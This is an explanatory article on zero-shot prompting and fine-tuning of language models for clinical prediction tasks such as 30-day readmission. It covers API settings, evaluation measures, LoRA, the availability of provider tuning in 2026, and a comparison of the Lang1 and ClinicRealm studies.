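# Zero-shot prompting of large language models in medicine and other high-stakes work, and how it differs from fine-tuned use

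## What a zero-shot request to a language model involves

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. In zero-shot prompting, the simplest way to use one, the user gives the model instructions and the material the task concerns, with no solved examples and no further training. The main alternative is fine-tuning, in which the user trains an existing model further on chosen examples. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. Hospitals and researchers often judge a model by a zero-shot test because such a test needs no training data and little engineering.

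Suppose a hospital wants to predict from a short discharge note whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Someone sends the question and the note to a model. The model has already been trained extensively, and the request includes settings that the sender may not notice.

### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. The model predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), and the developers adjust its weights so that the correct token becomes slightly more probable. They repeat this step an enormous number of times. The training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, came to 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

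Before instruction tuning, a model continues text rather than answering questions. Given the question "Will this patient be readmitted?", it may well continue with a second question, because questions often come in lists. To change this, the provider trains the model further on examples that each pair an instruction and an input with a good output. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for radiology*, rightly class this instruction tuning as a form of fine-tuning. Providers have therefore already fine-tuned practically every assistant that a hospital can rent.

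Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People compare or rate the model's replies, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), this stage especially improves performance on tasks given without examples. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, go through more reinforcement learning, much of it on problems whose answers a computer can check.

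The model's weights stay fixed after training, so if a hospital sent it ten thousand discharge notes, it would handle the last no better than the first.

### What "zero-shot" has meant

The term "zero-shot" is older than large language models. In machine learning it first meant recognising a category absent from the training data, such as identifying a zebra after training on horses and a written description of stripes.

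*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave "zero-shot" its present use. It described four settings that differ in how much task-specific data they need. In the zero-shot setting, the model received only an instruction in ordinary language. One-shot added a single worked example to the prompt, and few-shot added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Fine-tuning, which the paper did not try on GPT-3, usually took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The paper's zero-shot illustration, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints, was the line "Translate English to French:" followed by the word "cheese" and an arrow. The few-shot version put pairs such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer" between the instruction and "cheese".

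Brown and colleagues gave two caveats about zero-shot prompting that later users of the term have tended to leave out. They called it "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person asked to make a table of 200-metre world records would not know which columns to include. They also left open whether a model learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

The second point matters more now than it did in 2020. The GPT-3 model tested then had no instruction tuning, so an instruction was just more text to continue. Current models have had a great deal of instruction tuning, often on tasks close to the user's. Outsiders usually can't tell how close, because developers often train on large corpora that they do not disclose (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*). The "zero" counts only the examples in the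 user's prompt, so a prompt that adds "Let's think step by step" is still zero-shot. When someone compares a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one, both have had the provider's training, and the fine-tuned one has had the user's as well.

### One request, field by field

An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a model that its provider runs. Each request is a bundle of named fields, which OpenAI lists in OpenAI's *Create a model response* and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in Anthropic's *Create*. For the readmission question, the hospital might put this in the user message:

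> Will this patient be readmitted to hospital, for any reason, within 30 days of discharge? Answer yes or no, and give the probability of readmission as a number from 0 to 1.
>
> Discharge note: 71-year-old woman, admitted for five days with worsening heart failure. Third admission this year. Lost 5 kg on intravenous diuretics; breathing comfortably on room air. Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL at discharge, up from 1.3. Home on oral furosemide, metoprolol and lisinopril. Lives alone. Cardiology appointment in three weeks.

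A possible reply is "yes" with a probability of 0.55. The other fields affect how the model arrives at it.

**Model name.** A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that a program can request by name. OpenAI accepts both "gpt-5.5" and the dated name "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, an undated name is itself a snapshot from Claude 4.6 onward, while a short name for an earlier model points to its latest dated version. Anthropic adds that the software around the weights, such as safety classifiers and the code that picks each token, can still change and slightly alter the replies. So the exact model name and the test date both belong in any write-up, especially since providers eventually retire snapshots.

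**System prompt.** This field holds standing instructions, separate from the user message. Here it might read: "You review hospital discharge notes. Use only the information in the note." OpenAI trains its models to give such instructions precedence over the user's. If the field is empty, the model responds in the default manner it learned in training.

**Temperature.** At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one. Temperature controls how random the draw is. On OpenAI's scale, which runs from 0 to 2, the most probable token is nearly always chosen when the temperature is near 0. Researchers have long set it to 0 to make tests repeatable, and McKinney and colleagues, in a revision dated October 2026, still describe a low temperature as usually necessary in healthcare. That advice no longer fits many of the models a hospital would test.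 In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature field unless reasoning is switched off, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value but the default, according to Anthropic. In *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, Google strongly recommends leaving the value at 1.0 for Gemini 3. That leaves the other remedy McKinney and colleagues propose, which is to run every case several times.

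**Reasoning effort.** This setting governs how much intermediate text a reasoning model produces before it answers. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them. The default varies by model. Anthropic's *Effort* lists "high" as the default for most Claude models and "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. A hospital that relies on the default and switches from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 therefore also lowers the effort from "high" to "medium", and a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the two changes. Google Cloud lists "high" as the default for one Gemini 3 model and "minimal" for another.

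The **output limit** caps the tokens that the model may generate, including its hidden reasoning. The answer to the readmission question is about two dozen tokens long, so a tester might reasonably allow 100. A reasoning model can use all 100 before it writes a visible word. OpenAI warns in its guide to reasoning models that the reply then comes back marked incomplete and may be empty, and it suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. If the tester's script scores a blank as a wrong answer, the hospital will record a clinical error when the model only ran out of tokens.

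By default, the model replies in free text. An output schema makes it return named values instead, here a "yes" or "no" and a number, which a program can read directly.

**Tools.** A request can let the model search the web or a set of files, or call the hospital's own software. Without tools, the model has only its weights and the prompt. It cannot look up the patient's earlier admissions, and it has no information about treatments newer than its training data unless the prompt includes it. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

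OpenAI accepts a request that specifies only a model and a message, and uses default settings for the rest. Its sample response for GPT-6.2 Astra shows a temperature of 1.0, plain-text output, no tools and no output limit. Storage is also on by default, so OpenAI keeps the response for at least 30 days, with some exceptions, unless the user turns storage off. If the request contains a real discharge note, leaving storage on affects the patient's privacy, even if the user never considered the setting.

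Typing the same note into a consumer chatbot gives the user even less control. The company behind the chatbot writes the system prompt, chooses most of the settings, may attach web search or a memory of past chats, and can change any of these at any time. If a doctor pastes twenty notes into one conversation, the input for the twentieth also includes the first nineteen and their answers. An API call includes no earlier messages unless the program sends or links to them, which is why McKinney and colleagues suggest a separate call for each case. The chatbot and the API can therefore give different results even when the model name is the same.

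### The scale of effort

Zero-shot prompting is the cheapest of several ways to get a model to do a task, and the costs rise roughly in this order:

| Approach | What the user adds | Do the weights change? | For the readmission question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Instructions | No | The note and the question |
| Few-shot | Solved examples in the prompt | No | Also ten past notes with their known outcomes |
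| Retrieval | A search system that puts relevant documents in the prompt | No | Also the patient's earlier records |
| Fine-tuning | A training set and a training run | Yes | A model trained on thousands of past notes and outcomes |

Retrieval is a little hard to place on this scale because it needs no labelled outcomes, but someone has to build and maintain the search. Users can also combine the approaches, for example by adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model.

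Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning once differed sharply in how much data they used. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, which limited Brown and colleagues to a few dozen examples. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, enough for thousands of notes as short as the one above. The two methods still differ in that only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Vahdati and colleagues note that some medical papers use "fine-tuning" and "prompting" interchangeably, so it is worth checking what a study did before relying on its label.

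### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose the hospital sends the model 100 old discharge notes. The reference label for each note, the answer the test counts as correct, comes from the hospital's records, which show that 20 of the patients came back within 30 days and 80 did not.

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Model answered "yes" | 12 | 18 |
| Model answered "no" | 8 | 62 |

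Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here (12 + 62) / 100, or 74%. Sensitivity is the share of readmitted patients whom the model flagged, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients not readmitted whom the model did not flag, here 62 of 80, or 77.5%.

A program that answers "no" every time would have 80% accuracy, better than the model's, but zero sensitivity. McKinney and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which only 5% of notes document a condition and a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a model predicts a fairly rare event such as readmission.

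AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the probabilities and ignores the yes-or-no answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two patients who came back had predicted probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and three who did not had 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each patient who came back with each who did not gives six pairs. The patient at 0.7 ranks above all three who did not come back, and the patient at 0.4 ranks above two, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83.

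Halving all five probabilities leaves the AUROC unchanged because their order stays the same. But a doctor who acts on the probabilities needs them to be calibrated, meaning they match how often the events happen. Among patients given a probability of 0.2, about one in five should come back.

### Capability and score

Each of these figures is a score: what one model did on one set of cases, with one prompt and one group of settings. Capability is what a model can do under the best conditions found so far, and the work of finding those conditions goes by the name of elicitation. (McKinney and colleagues use "capability evaluation" in another sense, for benchmark tests of general medical ability as opposed to tests in the clinic.)

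A zero-shot score can be accurate and still underestimate what a model can do. In the GPT-3 paper, the model correctly answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as fitted. The weights were the same throughout. The zero-shot test alone would have underestimated the model by about seven points, and the model might have been able to exceed 71.2%, which is only the best result Brown and colleagues found. Effort settings can have a similar effect. Anthropic recommends reserving the "max" level on Claude Fable 5.2 mainly for measuring the model's ceiling, which implies that a test at the default level may fall short of it. Scores can also overestimate a model, most obviously when the test questions were in its training data.

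Whether a zero-shot score is enough evidence depends on the claim. A hospital that will run one fixed prompt at default settings needs to know how that exact setup scores on its own patients. But one zero-shot run is weak evidence for a researcher's claim that language models cannot predict readmission. The researcher would also have to try better prompts, more reasoning effort, the patient's earlier records and probably fine-tuning. Even then, some of the shortfall would come from the task itself, because readmission depends partly on things that happen after the patient goes home, such as a fall or a missed prescription, which no model can read in a discharge note.

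## What fine-tuning changes in a model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples that the user chooses. For the readmission question, these are old discharge notes whose outcomes the hospital already knows. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same basic step as pretraining, but pretraining text covers almost every subject, while the hospital's training set may be a few thousand notes that each end in "yes" or "no".

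### A training run from start to finish

The hospital first assembles labelled pairs, each consisting of an input text x and the text y that the model should produce (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). Here x is the question with one discharge note, and y is "yes" or "no", taken from the hospital's records.

If there are 5,000 pairs, the hospital might use 4,000 for training, 500 for validation and 500 as a held-out set of test cases that nobody looks at until every setting is final. It should keep all of a patient's notes in the same set. If a woman with three admissions has one note in the training set and another in the held-out set, the model may score well on the second partly because it trained on the first.

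For each training pair, the software computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gave the correct text a low probability:

> loss = −[log P(first token of y) + log P(second token of y) + …]

Each probability depends on x and the earlier tokens of y. If the correct answer is "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.30, the loss is 1.20. The loss falls to 0.51 at a probability of 0.60 and to 0.01 at 0.99.

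The software then calculates how a small increase in each weight it may change would affect the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the step. The software usually averages the loss over a small batch of examples before each step, so with batches of 16, one pass through the 4,000 notes (an epoch) takes 250 updates.

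After each epoch the software computes the loss on the validation notes, without using them to update the model, and the engineer compares it with the training loss. Both normally fall at first. Later the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise, because the model is memorising individual notes, which is called overfitting. If the validation losses after four epochs are 0.52, 0.46, 0.44 and 0.47, the engineer keeps the saved copy, or checkpoint, from the third. Choosing the checkpoint this way makes the model's score on the validation notes slightly too favourable, so the hospital should report the score on the held-out set.

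A hosted service hides most of this from the user. In Google Cloud's guide *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the user uploads a file of examples and can set the number of epochs, the learning rate and the adapter size, though Google recommends its defaults for a first job. The validation file is optional, but a hospital that leaves it out gets no warning of overfitting during the run.

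Providers also sell reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the user supplies prompts and a scoring function instead of correct answers. The function scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* recommends it for tasks that need heavy reasoning and for tasks where users can judge an answer but don't already have a correct one. The hospital already knows which patients were readmitted, so supervised fine-tuning is the natural choice for predicting readmission.

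### LoRA: training a small addition

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores each weight it trains along with two running averages for that weight. Hu and colleagues report that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, requires 1.2 terabytes of memory.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that. A model's weights sit mainly in large matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the model's internal representation of the text. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

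> W' = W + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 update to it is the product of two smaller matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each has 65,536 weights, so the software trains 131,072 weights, or one for every 128 in the original matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the original matrix's rows and columns.

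The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can alter every entry of W. But A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16 weighted sums, and B turns those sums into adjustments to the 4,096 outgoing numbers. The update can therefore respond to only 16 patterns in the input at that point in the model. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task requires few such patterns. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, though the full rank was as high as 12,288.

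Training starts with B set to zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like the original. The loop described above then changes only A and B. The software also multiplies BA by a constant, which acts much like the learning rate. After training, an engineer can add BA to W and run the model at its original speed, or subtract it to get the original back. Hu and colleagues cut the training memory for GPT-3 to 350 gigabytes. The trained addition, called an adapter, took up 35 megabytes, so a hundred tuned versions sharing one base model would fit in about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. These savings help explain how a cloud company can offer tuning to many customers, because it can keep one copy of the base model and swap adapters.

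Hu and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. Full fine-tuning averaged 91.1, and LoRA, which trained 4.7 million weights, averaged 91.3. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA needs less training data, but full fine-tuning has the higher potential quality. GLUE's tasks are short and simple, so they may not show a difference that would appear on harder ones.

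Vahdati and colleagues describe a project in which Shi and others trained Llama 3 70B, whose weights Meta publishes, to write the conclusions of radiology reports. Even with more than 6.5 million reports available, QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that stores the fixed weights at 4 bits each, performed about as well as full fine-tuning. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 65 billion weights takes up about 33 gigabytes and can be tuned on one 48-gigabyte graphics processor.

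### What labels can teach that instructions often cannot

An instruction can contain only what someone has written down. When a clinic codes its visits for billing and statistics, some of its conventions are in a manual, which a user can paste into the prompt. Others are habits of the clinic's coders, such as which of two defensible codes they choose for a diabetic patient with early kidney disease. Several thousand past notes with their codes contain those habits even if nobody at the clinic could state them.

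The model also learns base rates from the labels, meaning how often something happens in a given group. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for notes like the heart-failure example, and the training set has 1,000 similar notes, 250 of them for patients who were readmitted. The average loss on those notes is 0.75 at a probability of 0.55, 0.65 at 0.10 and 0.56 at 0.25. The loss is lowest at 0.25, the observed rate, so training pushes the probability towards it. Giving the hospital's readmission rate in the prompt would have part of the same effect.

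Fine-tuning teaches a model how often each answer occurs in the training set. Engineers often balance this set so that half the answers are "yes", because positive cases are otherwise scarce. A model tuned on a balanced set to predict readmission will overestimate the risk in a hospital where one patient in five returns, unless someone corrects its probabilities afterwards.

Fine-tuning has its clearest advantage when the statistical links between notes and outcomes are weak. For example, perhaps 25% of patients whose notes mention refusing home nursing are readmitted, against 20% of other patients. A discharge note may contain dozens of such hints, and no doctor could list them all with the right weight for each. A model can learn them from examples, but it needs many. Detecting a gap between 25% and 20% takes roughly 1,100 notes with the phrase and 1,100 without, at the conventional 5%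 significance threshold and 80% power. This is only a rough guide, because a model can combine many hints without being sure of any one of them. Still, Google's advice to supply at least 100 to 500 examples seems better suited to teaching a format or a coding habit than to predicting readmission.

A fixed output format used to be a common reason to fine-tune. It is a weaker reason now that a request can include an output schema, but a schema can't impose a house style on a page of prose. Radiologists, for example, end a report with an "impression", a short conclusion drawn from the findings. Vahdati and colleagues describe Radiology-GPT, which its developers tuned on pairs of findings and impressions so that it would write impressions as radiologists do.

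A fine-tuned model learns the mistakes in its training data as readily as the conventions. If a clinic's coders habitually fail to record obesity, a model tuned on their labels will learn to leave it out, and it will still score well when tested against labels from the same coders.

### What fine-tuning can damage

The fine-tuning loss depends only on the training pairs, so it doesn't penalise changes in how the model handles other requests. But training adjusts weights that the model also uses for those requests. When the model loses earlier skills as a result, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

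A model tuned on 4,000 discharge notes that all end in "yes" or "no" may learn to answer any discharge note with one word. If asked to summarise a note for the patient's family doctor, it might answer "no". Similarly, a reasoning model tuned on answers without reasoning may stop working through the case before answering. Fine-tuning may also weaken the provider's safety training, because the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests depends on the same weights.

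Other damage appears only when the patients or the records change. A model tuned on notes from adult wards has learned nothing from them about newborns, but it will still produce a probability for a newborn. A hospital may also introduce a new note template with a question about home nursing that every doctor has to answer. The phrase then appears in every note and stops predicting anything, but the tuned model still treats it as a warning sign. A zero-shot model can also misread a new template, but it never depended on that link between the phrase and the outcome.

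LoRA does not prevent this damage, since the software adds BA to the original weights whatever the request. It does make the damage easy to undo, because the original weights are intact. The simplest precaution is to use the tuned model only for the task it was tuned on and send everything else to the base model. Training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate, or mixing some general examples into the training set also limits the change. The amount of damage varies from run to run, so a hospital that wants one model for several jobs should test it on all of them before and after tuning.

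### Kinds of specialised model

Medical papers use "specialised" for models with quite different training. Some were fine-tuned on the task they perform. For example, Chao and colleagues tuned a small Llama model to summarise echocardiography reports, work that Vahdati and colleagues also cover. A readmission model tuned on a hospital's notes and outcomes would be specialised in this sense.

Other models are fine-tuned on text from a whole field, such as medical articles, conversations between doctors and patients, or thousands of exam questions with answers. This can improve a model's medical vocabulary and its exam scores. But there is little reason to expect it to help much with predicting readmission. The answer to an exam question about heart failure, for example, may name the drug to prescribe, but not whether a particular patient returned to hospital.

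Pretraining on clinical notes uses large numbers of hospital records and no labels. The model learns doctors' abbreviations, the layout of the notes and something about the usual order of events. Researchers at NYU Langone Health pretrained their Lang1 models on the hospital's records mixed with web text, then fine-tuned them on particular tasks.

If a general model beats a "medical" model at predicting readmission, the meaning of the result depends on what data the medical model was tuned on. If developers tuned it on exam questions, the result is not evidence against tuning on readmission itself. The quickest check is whether the training data included the outcome being tested.

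### Labels, cost and privacy

Readmission labels take almost no extra work, because the hospital's records already show who came back, though they may miss patients who went to another hospital. Labels that depend on judgement take much more work. If two clinicians each spend three minutes deciding how urgent a case is, labelling 2,000 cases takes 200 hours of their combined time.

A tuned model can also cost more to run. From Gemini 3 onward, Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base model's price for each request to a tuned version, plus a charge for training. A small tuned model may still be cheaper than a large one used zero-shot, so a hospital should compare total costs for the number of requests it expects to make.

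Fine-tuning also increases the risk to privacy. A zero-shot test can use a hundred notes with the names removed, while a training set may need thousands of real ones. Amazon Web Services promises in *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) that customers' data never leaves its secure environment during customisation. (The gain in the title is the company's own figure.) Google lets customers protect tuning jobs and tuned models with their own encryption keys. Vahdati and colleagues favour a stricter arrangement, in which the hospital tunes and runs an open model inside its own secure systems. Even then, a model can memorise passages of its training text and reproduce them later, so the hospital should guard the adapter as carefully as the notes.

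### What a hospital can still fine-tune in late 2026

An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, because its numbers are corrections to that model's W and are useless when added to a successor's weights. When the provider retires the base model, the hospital can reuse only its labelled notes, and has to run the training again on another model and repeat its tests.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start. On 2 July, OpenAI also shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. For tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, that date is 23 October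 2026.

Google, by contrast, is making fine-tuning available for more models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. All four are from Google's faster, cheaper Flash line, and the notes up to 23 November include no announcement of tuning for any Gemini 4 model. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer whose live service depends on tuned copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro asks whether they will stop working when Google shuts down the base model, and whether tuning will come to a newer Pro model.

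Anthropic's models are harder still to tune. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the models that customers can tune on Bedrock, its service for renting models. The only Claude model listed is Claude 3 Haiku, in a single region. Anthropic retired that model on its own API on 20 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, but partner clouds set their own dates, and AWS's retirement date for the tuning region was 10 September. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* bars new tuning jobs once a model becomes "Legacy", as Claude 3 Haiku did on 10 March. The same rule has blocked new jobs on Llama 3.1 and 3.3 since 30 September, so Amazon's own Nova models are the only language models on the Bedrock list still open to new tuning jobs.

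Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, are the most dependable option. Google's *End-to-end guide* gives a recipe for fine-tuning its open-weight Gemma 4 on rented hardware, and a hospital with suitable processors can do the fine-tuning on site. AWS will stop serving Llama 3.1 on 30 March 2027, but a hospital that has downloaded the weights can keep running its tuned copy indefinitely. The hospital must then handle maintenance and security itself.

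A hospital starting now cannot fine-tune GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and Google has announced no tuning for Gemini 4. In practice, the hospital can either use one of these models zero-shot or tune a smaller or older model itself. Comparing the two shows which setup works better for the hospital, but it does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the base models also differ.

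## Zero-shot and fine-tuned models compared on the same tasks

In March and April 2026, two research groups published large comparisons of zero-shot and fine-tuned models on hospital records, with opposite main results. At NYU Langone Health, a small model that the hospital's researchers had fine-tuned beat every large model they prompted zero-shot. In ClinicRealm, a benchmark based mostly on a Boston hospital's records, zero-shot models beat fine-tuned ones at making predictions from clinical notes.

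### Lang1 and five tasks at NYU

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a family of models with 100 million to 7 billion weights, pretrained on 80 billion tokens of NYU's notes and 627 billion tokens of web text. Its test suite, ReMedE, draws on 668,331 notes and covers readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness and the denial of insurance claims. The model receives the discharge note for readmission and the doctor's admission note for the other four tasks. All the test notes date from 2024, later than anything in the pretraining data, much as they would if the hospital used the model.

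Jiang and colleagues turned every task into a multiple-choice question. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50% is guessing.

| Model | Weights | Use | Mean AUROC over five tasks | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 85.2% | 76.7%, 95.9% |
| Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 70 billion | Fine-tuned with LoRA | 80.5% | 70.4%, 91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Zero-shot | 72.5% | 60.4%, 94.2% |
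| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 72.4% | 64.4%, 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Zero-shot | 59.5% | 49.4%, 69.8% |

DeepSeek R1's high score on one task, predicting death in hospital, raised its average considerably. It scored 94.2% on that task, against 95.9% for Lang1, but averaged about 67% on the other four, where Lang1 averaged about 83%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that signs of approaching death are common in the medical literature and in case reports on the web, so a general model's pretraining data include them. The data presumably include very little about which claims New York insurers reject.

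Fine-tuning alone did not produce Lang1's lead. Llama 3.2 1B, a model of about the same size, only tied with zero-shot DeepSeek R1 after fine-tuning on the same tasks. The pretraining on clinical notes mattered most when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled notes, Lang1 scored 17.9 points higher than a version of Llama 3.2 1B with extra pretraining on biomedical text. Even with 362,259 labelled discharge notes, starting from the pretrained Lang1 gave an AUROC 4.7 points higher than starting from random weights.

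The researchers also tested whether the ability to predict these outcomes appears during pretraining, before any labels. They saved copies of Lang1 throughout pretraining and tested each one zero-shot. Reading comprehension improved steadily, but AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed near chance, even after general instruction tuning. The experiment only covered models with up to 7 billion weights, and DeepSeek R1 scored well above chance on average, so it does not show what much larger models learn without labels.

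In an earlier version of the paper (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), zero-shot scores on the four tasks other than predicting death ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%. The model with the lowest score ranked patients worse than chance, so it was probably not doing the task in any useful sense.

Pretraining Lang1-1B took about 30 days on 64 graphics processors, which would cost roughly $180,000 at cloud prices. A large hospital system could afford that, but few hospitals have 80 billion tokens of notes to train on.

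### ClinicRealm

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 generative language models, 5 BERT models and 11 conventional prediction models. BERT models are an older, usually smaller kind of language model used to classify text rather than write it. Most of the records come from MIMIC, a collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that outside researchers can request. Each test set has 200 patients, and for the MIMIC tasks the fully trained models learned from 8,750 others.

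| Prediction from notes | Best zero-shot model | Best fine-tuned BERT model (GatorTron) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, from notes of the first 24 hours | 90.8% (DeepSeek R1) | 88.0% |
| Death in hospital, from the discharge summary | 97.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 91.5% |
| Readmission within 30 days, from the discharge summary | 87.6% (o3-mini-high) | 76.0% |

GatorTron's two scores on discharge summaries come from a revised preprint of the same work (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which reports runs from April 2025. GatorTron had an advantage over the zero-shot models because its pretraining text included notes from MIMIC-III, the source of the admission notes.

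On structured records (tables of laboratory values and vital signs over time), the order reversed. AdaCare, a neural network designed for such data, scored 94.3% at identifying patients who died in hospital, while GPT-5 scored 81.3% zero-shot. For readmission, a fully trained conventional network scored 82.5% and GPT-5 65.7%. Adding the table to the discharge summary lowered GPT-5's AUROC from 97.6% to 92.0% for death and from 86.3% to 73.8% for readmission.

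Zhu and colleagues tried three prompts on the structured records. The base prompt listed each patient's values, an optimised prompt had better formatting and fuller instructions, with units and normal ranges, and a third version added example cases. When GPT-4o predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV, its AUROC was 77.0% with the base prompt, 76.2% with the optimised prompt and 86.0% with the examples. Zhu and colleagues call the 86.0% a zero-shot result, but it is a few-shot one because the prompt included examples. They compare it with conventional models trained on only ten patients, the best of which scored 80.0%.

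No single prompt was best in every case. In the preprint, the fuller prompt raised DeepSeek R1's AUROC for readmission from 65.3% to 73.9% but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 66.7% to 62.7%. Better prompts more reliably helped get an answer at all from smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B. When a model gave no prediction, Zhu and colleagues entered a probability of 0.5, so a model that often broke the required format got a lower AUROC for reasons unrelated to medicine.

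Five clinicians also rated the explanations that the best models wrote. Explanations of readmission predictions from discharge summaries received the lowest ratings, 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety, although the AUROC for that task reached 87.6%. The clinicians reviewed 100 cases, covering both outcomes and both kinds of record, of which 60 were false alarms and one was a missed case. In 17 of the false alarms, a clinician found that the model had cited something untrue about the patient. A model can have a high AUROC and still raise this many false alarms, but the number suggests that the predicted probabilities were much too high.

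### Why the two studies disagree

The studies nearly agree about death in hospital. From notes written early in the stay, DeepSeek R1 scored 94.2% at NYU and 90.8% on MIMIC, in each case within three points of the best fine-tuned model. They disagree about readmission. DeepSeek R1 was the best zero-shot model at NYU, and it scored no higher than 71.1% on any task except death, while o3-mini-high reached 87.6% for readmission on MIMIC. The readmission tests differed in several ways:

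| | NYU | ClinicRealm |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Private, from 2024 | MIMIC-IV, open to researchers on request |
| Share of patients readmitted | About 11% | 26.5% |
| Fine-tuned rival | Lang1-1B, up to 362,259 labelled notes | GatorTron, 345 million weights, 8,750 labelled notes |
| Text for fine-tuned models | 512 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Text for zero-shot models | 512 tokens, with a check at full length | Up to 8,192 tokens |
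| Source of the probability | The model's choice among options | A number that the model writes after an analysis |

The best-supported explanation for the two papers' different results is that their fine-tuned models differed in strength. Lang1 had far more labels than GatorTron, and its pretraining text came from the same hospital. Jiang and colleagues' results show that both matter. If they had fine-tuned only Llama 3.2 1B, they would have reported a tie with zero-shot DeepSeek R1, and the two papers would look much less opposed.

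Some of ClinicRealm's high scores come from tests where the outcome is already in the text. A discharge summary describes the whole stay, so a model that identifies whether the patient died during it is classifying a document. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased" before the test, but the rest of a summary can still reveal the outcome, for example by describing a move to comfort care. The best AUROC fell from 97.9% on summaries to 90.8% on notes from the first 24 hours. The patients differ too, but much of the drop is probably because the model has to predict the outcome from early notes instead of reading it in a summary.

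The readmission test may also have this problem, even though nobody knows at discharge who will return, because 17 of its 200 patients died in hospital. Zhu and colleagues count a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. If they also count these 17 as positive cases, a model could identify almost a third of the 53 positives just by noticing that the patient had died. If o3-mini-high ranked all 17 at the top, its AUROC for the remaining patients would be about 82%, which is still high.

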